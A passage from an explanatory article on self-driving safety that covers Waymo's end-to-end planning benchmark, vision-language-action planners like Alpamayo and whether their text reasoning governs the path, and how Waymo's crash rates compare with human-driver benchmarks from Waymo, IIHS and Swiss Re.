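Here s is the rated path's score, and r is the new path's deviation from it divided by the deviation allowed, using the larger of the sideways and lengthways ratios. At about 25 mph or more, the deviation allowed after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. If the rated path scored 9, a path 1.8 metres to one side also scores 9, and a path 2.2 metres to one side scores 5.4. A path far from all three rated paths scores 4.

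The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) tests the rater score in a simulator where other vehicles react. The path with the highest rater score was also the best on the simulator's measures of collisions, progress and rule-breaking 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recorded one.

The scoring is still lenient. An allowance of 1.8 metres is about the width of a car, so a planner could earn a 9 with a path that hits a cyclist whom the rated path cleared by a metre. A planner that turns right when every rated path turns left still gets a 4. The raters also chose moments when the recorded car had already begun to respond, and the planner receives that car's recent motion, so it may score well partly by continuing a manoeuvre that another driver began.

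### Small gains, and a harder category

Most of the scores below come from *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). All the scores are based on clips whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden.

| Planner | Produces text before the path | Overall score | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 | 6.67 |
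| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 | 6.94 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 | 6.89 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 | 7.20 |
| DriveMA, 2 billion parameters | Yes | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| DriveMA, 4 billion parameters | Yes | 8.08 | 7.17 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.14 | Not reported |

A planner can score 8.1 overall and still fail in many scenes. If it scored 9 on the scenes it handled well and 4 on the rest, an average of 8.1 would mean it failed on 18% of scenes. The overall score is also an average over the 11 categories, so a gain of 0.06 could come from improving a single category by about 0.6.

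Every planner for which Zheng and colleagues list a Spotlight score, including several left out of the table, scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on the Spotlight scenes than overall. This is partly because people chose those scenes for their difficulty. But the scenes are also the benchmark's closest match to the strange events at issue in the argument about scale.

The results give only modest support to the idea that model size and the quantity of training data matter most. Doubling the size of DriveMA raised its overall score by 0.02 and lowered its Spotlight score by 0.08. In a separate test on Waymo's internal clips, training a simple baseline on the rare clips raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several answers to 7.39. HMVLM, a planner trained only on Waymo's dataset, scored 7.74, higher than AutoVLA, which was trained on three datasets.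 Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extra data helps planners that reason in text, with Poutine as their best example. The planners differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether extra data helps.

Feedback on what counts as good driving helped more. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning with only 479 rated examples and raised the score of one version of their planner from 7.80 to 8.01. The reward was the benchmark's own scoring formula, so some of the gain may reflect the raters' preferences rather than safer driving.

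During the test, each of these planners produced one five-second path from one moment but did not drive it, because Xu and colleagues judged realistic camera simulation too expensive.

### How a vision-language-action model drives

Several of the leading planners are vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it on driving data. The network takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a description or a chain of reasoning, and then produces a path for the car to follow.

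In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the text is a single sentence that links a cause to an action, such as slowing down because of speed bumps ahead. A second network, the action expert, turns the images, instructions and sentence into a path. It starts from random numbers and improves them in ten steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ, tₖ, C)

Here xₖ is the unfinished path at step k, tₖ is how far along the process is, Δt is one tenth, and C is all of the network's input, including the sentence it generated. The function v, learned from recorded drives, gives the direction in which to change the path.

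General knowledge could help when driving data contains no example of an object. Suppose a paddling pool blows across the road. The driving recordings may not include one, but the internet has plenty of photographs of paddling pools and text about how light they are. A network pretrained on internet data may therefore represent the pool as light and harmless, and the children who might run after it as the danger. A classifier restricted to a list of road users cannot represent either idea.

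However, text seldom describes how far a pool will slide in two seconds or how hard a car can brake on a wet road. RAP, which produces no text, scored within 0.04 points of DriveMA, so the benchmark shows at most a small advantage for language.

### Alpamayo in a simulator

Seo and Joa tested how much the sentence helps when the model actually drives. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recordings of real drives that redraws each camera image from wherever the car has moved. They also changed the strength of the sentence's influence. At each step they computed the direction v with and without the sentence and used

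v_without + w × (v_with − v_without)

The sentence has no effect when w is 0, and the model behaves as NVIDIA released it when w is 1. A small extra network chose w at each step. The car passed a ten-second scene if it stayed on the road and caused no collision.

| Influence of the sentence | Scenes passed, out of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
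| Full (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

The reasoning seems to help, but each version drove each scene only once. The version with full reasoning passed nine more scenes than the version with none, which could easily be chance. The drop from 21 collisions to 7 is harder to attribute to chance. Even the best version failed in about one scene in eight. The car also made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds, which would be far too slow beside a school queue.

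In the simulator, the car's largest distance from the recorded path averaged a little over a metre, so the results are little evidence of what Alpamayo would do after a big swerve.

### Whether the reasoning governs the path

A sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" looks like an explanation, and it would help crash investigators if it were accurate. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such sentences are accurate by changing the text but not the images.

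When the researchers changed Alpamayo 1.5's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", the path moved an average of 0.64 metres more than when they reworded the decision without changing its meaning. Blanking out the cameras moved the path 3.3 metres. For ORION, another driving model, reversing the decision had no more effect than rewording it. AutoVLA reacted more strongly when they deleted its text than when they changed the text's meaning.

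They also compared unedited sentences with the paths that followed. AutoVLA's path went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because it used the side on which the path ended, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of its original heading.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme version of the test, replacing ORION's reasoning with the word "depicts" repeated over and over. This shortened ORION's planned path more than a coherent text that had led it to brake, so the text was influencing ORION through something other than its meaning.

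The meaning of the text did affect how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. On an empty road, a false sentence saying there was a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in six seconds. When the researchers put a pedestrian near the kerb and gave the model text saying the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These tests used CARLA, a simulator whose images look different from Alpamayo's training data, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper limit.

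The two teams' results are compatible. Alpamayo's text has some influence on the path, but its cameras have more, and the text matters most when an object is hard to see. The text is useless as an explanation unless it controls the path, but then a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Zheng and colleagues rewarded DriveMA for following its own stated action, which raised agreement from 88.5% to 98.8%, but the stated action can still be wrong.

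### Generating events that nobody recorded

Engineers can also create rare events in simulation. In a hand-built simulator, somebody places each pedestrian and writes rules for how they move. A learned world model instead trains on recorded video to predict

p(next images | past images, the car's action)

Engineers feed each prediction back into the model as the start of the next, which produces a video that responds to the car's steering and braking. They can change the starting scene by adding fog or a loose horse. *SUV* (2026) applies a related idea inside the planner, which learns to generate video of the scene ahead. Seo and Joa list its score on Waymo's benchmark as 7.94. That score suggests that predicting video is compatible with good planning, but it doesn't test whether invented rare events make a planner safer.

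A world model can combine things that nobody recorded together. If its training videos include horses in fields and fog in cities, it may generate a convincing horse in a foggy city. It could also add an elephant if it were trained on wildlife films. But those films don't show how an elephant reacts to a robotaxi, so the model has to base the reaction on how other animals behave, and there is no recording to check it against. If the generated elephants always back away, a planner trained on them will learn to keep driving.

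Without specific prompting, an accurate world model would also generate rare events only as often as they occur on the road. Engineers have to prompt it for these events, which again requires thinking of them first. Doing so also changes the mix of the training data. If rare events make up 0.03% of real miles but 10% of the training data, they are over 300 times as common in training as on the road, and the network may start braking for shadows and empty bags unless engineers correct for the difference.

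Researchers could measure how well this works by replacing every real recording of animals in the training data with generated ones, then testing the planner on the real recordings. Good results would show that a simulator can supply at least that kind of missing data.

### Recognising the unfamiliar and slowing down

A car may not need to understand a strange object if it can detect that something is strange and slow down. The softmax probabilities described earlier are a poor guide, because they stay the same when every score falls by the same amount. One alternative adds up the raw evidence:

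familiarity = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

This gives 5.1 for the autorickshaw in the earlier example, which had scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0. If all four scores were 10 lower, the result would be −4.9. Engineers choose a threshold below which the car treats the object as unfamiliar.

A detector can also measure how far a world model's prediction of the next moment is from what happens, as Hu and colleagues do. When the error is large, their software hands over control at a lower level of predicted danger, which makes it more cautious in places it models badly. A driverless car could slow down instead of handing over control.

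False alarms are the main difficulty. Road-obstacle benchmarks commonly report the share of harmless pixels that a detector flags when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. In a two-megapixel image, a rate of 0.1% means about 2,000 wrong pixels. The software can ignore them if they are scattered, but if they form a single square patch, it is about 45 pixels wide and could look like a box in the road. A car doing 30 mph and analysing ten images a second processes 1,200 images per mile, so to limit false alarms to one per mile, the detector must avoid them in more than 99.9% of images.

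The effect of that one alarm per mile depends on how the car responds. If it eases from 30 mph to 15 mph for three seconds and speeds up again, it loses about 3 seconds per mile, which most passengers would tolerate. If it brakes hard instead, and one needless stop in 100,000 leads to a rear-end collision, each car would have one every 100,000 miles on average. That is more often than human drivers have crashes that injure someone, though many of the rear-end collisions would be minor. Asking for help wouldn't work either, because a fleet of 3,000 cars averaging 15 mph would send 45,000 requests an hour to Waymo's 70 or so remote agents.

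If one mile in 3,000 contains a rare event, as in Waymo's logs, there would also be about 3,000 false alarms for every real one.

Many dangerous situations look familiar. A stopped school bus, an open freeway ramp with a closure sign beside it and a row of cars outside a school are all ordinary sights. A detector of unfamiliar objects might not have flagged any of them.

### Whether new kinds of event run out

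Critics of the argument from scale reply that new kinds of event keep appearing on the road. One way to express Koopman's view that the tail is heavy is to assume that the number of kinds a fleet has met grows as n^β, where n is the number of miles it has driven and β is between 0 and 1. The rate at which it meets new kinds then falls as n^(β−1). Cutting that rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many miles if β is 0.5, and 100,000 times as many if β is 0.8. A company can use the Good-Turing estimate to measure this rate from its own logs.

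Road hazards also change over time. Electric scooters were not a common hazard until companies began renting them out by the thousand, so older recordings would not have contained them, however many there were. Hu and colleagues add that simply adding data can make a system worse at things it used to do well, just as Waymo's update made its cars worse at handling school buses.

Supporters of scale can accept all this, because a new kind of event is dangerous only if the car handles it badly:

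dangerous surprises per mile = new kinds per mile × share handled badly

A network that generalised well could keep the second number small even if the first never reached zero. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly that share falls as models and datasets grow. Waymo's benchmark measures it only indirectly. Its training and test clips come from the same 11 categories, so a planner may have trained on events similar to those in the test. Some cities appear only in the test clips, and publishing separate scores for them would give a fairer measure of how planners perform in new places.

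A stronger experiment would remove whole kinds of event from training, such as all animals or all police traffic breaks, and then test models of several sizes on those events in closed loop. If failures on the missing kinds fell steadily as model size and training data grew, without a rise in needless braking, the critics would have to explain why real roads should be different. If the overall score kept rising while failures on the missing kinds stayed level, the case for scale would be much weaker. DriveMA's slightly lower Spotlight score at twice the size is very weak evidence against scale.

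Fleet records could provide the same evidence from real roads. A company would need to count failures of a kind it had never logged before per million driverless miles, while keeping its service area and weather limits fixed. Otherwise, expanding to a new city could raise the rate and parking the cars during storms could lower it, regardless of what the network had learned.

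## Waymo's crash record: the evidence on the other side

Researchers divide robotaxi crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar streets, because a list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and its crash record is the best evidence that machine learning can already handle busy, disorderly city streets.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. They drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Press reports in May 2026 still cited the December 2025 total of 170 million miles.

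| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
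| Motorcyclist crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human figures as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's counts. For example, seven pedestrian crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 2.8 to 14.4 over the same distance, which is 3% to 16% of the 93 expected at the human rate. The best single estimate is about one thirteenth of the human rate.

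These figures include every crash, regardless of fault. The largest drop in numbers was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. In percentage terms, the reduction was largest for single-vehicle crashes (2 against 72) and smallest for rear-end crashes (88 against 169).

Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes in its update to December 2025 and a 94% reduction in its update to March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The change isn't good evidence of steady improvement, because each update includes all the earlier miles and one more serious crash would lower the latest figure by almost two points.

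### Building a human benchmark

Police records leave out many minor crashes that robotaxi companies have to report, so Waymo's researchers compare only the more serious outcomes in the table. They use human drivers' crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo's cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage includes both vehicles, so the count should include both too. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the crash rate would make them look nearly 80% worse than they are.

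Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so the researchers weight the human rate by where Waymo drives:

benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose the human rate is 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere. If people drive 20% of their miles downtown, their average is 3.2. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles there, the fair benchmark is 6.2.

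NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68. This raises the human benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars. As a result, Waymo's rate is 82% below the benchmark rather than 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

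The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison could favour either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars drive.

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work. They published their method and results in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first in 2024, after 7.1 million miles, and again in 2025, after 56.7 million. Waymo says the later paper found reductions of 92% for pedestrian injury crashes and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Reviewers haven't checked each new update, but Waymo releases the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

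### What insurers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a more independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The check isn't fully independent, since Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and the robotaxi mileage comes from Waymo. The study is a preprint that had not yet passed peer review.

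The researchers removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported ones to the human total. They read the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. They counted the crashes for which they answered "yes" or "maybe", which were 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies. Of the crashes they counted, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

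Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. Thirty-one of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 6 of their crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Waymo's injury rate would then have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%, counting unknown outcomes as injuries for both.

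The study also provides reasonable evidence that Waymo's cautious software isn't causing a large increase in rear-end crashes by braking hard for false alarms. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the interval extends from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo jointly compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in that comparison. Unlike the crash rates, liability claims depend partly on who was to blame.

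Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, and the reductions were similar, at 86% and 90%. Emergency braking also can't explain a gap this large. By Waymo's account, it roughly halves crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about 12% of the total.

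Raw crash counts can give a very different impression from crash rates. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes per million miles fell, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

### How much depends on San Francisco

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result in any city with a long record, but Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes there. The next table compares the human benchmarks behind these results in injury crashes per million miles, with IIHS's rates divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes.

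| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS's human rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

Waymo's and IIHS's benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, even though they cover different years, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. IIHS's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use, many of them dense and crowded. Waymo's benchmark is therefore probably the fairer comparison, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers.

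If IIHS's corrected rate replaced Waymo's benchmark in San Francisco, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 625. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would still be 71% below that figure, compared with 82% below the original one.

The results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are less certain. In IIHS's smaller sample, driverless Waymo cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the uncertainty intervals for all three groups include no difference.

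At IIHS's uncorrected rates, human drivers would be expected to have about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 each with cyclists and motorcyclists over all 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would still be clearly fewer, but its nine cyclist and eight motorcyclist crashes could be fewer by chance. This is a harsh test, because it ignores unreported crashes and gives San Francisco much less weight than Waymo's own mileage does. With the correction, the expected numbers rise to about 34, 20 and 20, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the three reductions, though the evidence is strongest for pedestrians.

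### Miles and mistakes outside the record

Waymo withdraws its cars in some storms, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through them. If Waymo's cars were no better than human drivers in the conditions both drive in, about 82% of human injury crashes would have to occur in conditions Waymo avoids. Weather can't plausibly account for that many, because only 5% of the human crashes in IIHS's sample happened on wet roads. But the record can't show how Waymo's cars would have driven through the floods they avoided.

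Road speed is a more serious concern. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in IIHS's sample happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Waymo's weighting by area should remove some of this difference, but a fast main road and a quiet side street can be in the same area. Crashes at higher speeds cause worse injuries, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes may be somewhat overstated.

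Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and counts only crashes in which something touched the robotaxi. The cars' entries into closed freeway lanes are excluded on both grounds, because the cars hit nothing. Passing a school bus illegally or blocking an ambulance doesn't count either. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, that crash is also left out. Waymo excludes such crashes because police data don't count untouched vehicles. This treats robotaxis and human drivers equally, but robotaxis may cause more of these crashes if they stop in unusual places.

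Waymo's crash record covers a limited range of roads and weather. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow. The record does show that the cars handle pedestrians, cyclists and double-parked vehicles well on these streets, with remote staff available, but it doesn't show how they handle roads without lanes.

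The average also combines every software version. A release used for three months would drive about 50 million miles at Waymo's recent pace. It would have about 0.6 serious crashes at the overall rate, or about 1.1 if it were twice as dangerous. Those numbers are too small to distinguish the two cases, so an update that made the cars less safe would take a long time to show up in the total.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

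If deaths happen independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rN)

For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than r, this chance has to fall to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, N has to be about 3/r. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 250 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so N would range from 214 to 272 million miles.

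| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

Waymo has now driven more than 250 million miles, which is enough to draw conclusions about deaths only if there were none. It combines deaths with serious injuries in its reports and says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. If Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it marks the crash as unknown instead of counting it as serious. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 90%.

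The national death rate is only a rough comparison for Waymo because it includes freeways and rural roads. In IIHS's sample of city streets, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than that. IIHS found no deaths in Waymo's crashes up to December 2024, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

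Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and used simulation to replace one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes involving drunk or speeding drivers, but the method can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that robotaxis might cause.

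The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, but cars that share software can fail together. Suppose a shared fault had a 2% chance each year of seriously injuring 500 people. It would cause ten serious injuries a year on average, yet there would be a 90% chance that a five-year record showed none of them. These numbers are invented, but no crash rate can rule out such a fault before it causes crashes. Engineers have to look for it in the design and in warnings such as the closed-lane incidents.

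A crash rate below the human average also doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Other companies

Waymo's results can't be applied to other companies. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). That comparison covered only about one million Waymo miles and 750,000 Cruise miles.

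Of the 159 police-reportable crashes that IIHS identified, including those with a safety driver aboard, Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, and Amazon's Zoox 10. Zoox's figure could reflect a good or bad safety record, because US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and firms other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. Nearly all the crash descriptions contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some descriptions completely. David Harkey, the institute's president, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large-scale expansion.

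*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage data. This comparison can show that junction crashes make up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not how often either group crashes. A company with twice the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers.

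Neither that comparison nor the IIHS study covers Tesla's robotaxis, because both use data that end in 2024 and Tesla started its service in 2025. Tesla, Waymo and Zoox each claim that their technology is safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but opening an investigation doesn't show how often the vehicle crashes. To compare Tesla with Waymo, researchers would need Tesla's crashes and mileage by city and month, with driverless miles separated from those driven with an employee supervising.

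Chinese robotaxi services on Chinese roads fall outside NHTSA's reporting order, so these US studies can't be used to rank them either. Judging their crash rates would require a benchmark of human drivers on the same Chinese streets. The two San Francisco benchmarks show how much a result can change when the human drivers come from even slightly different places.
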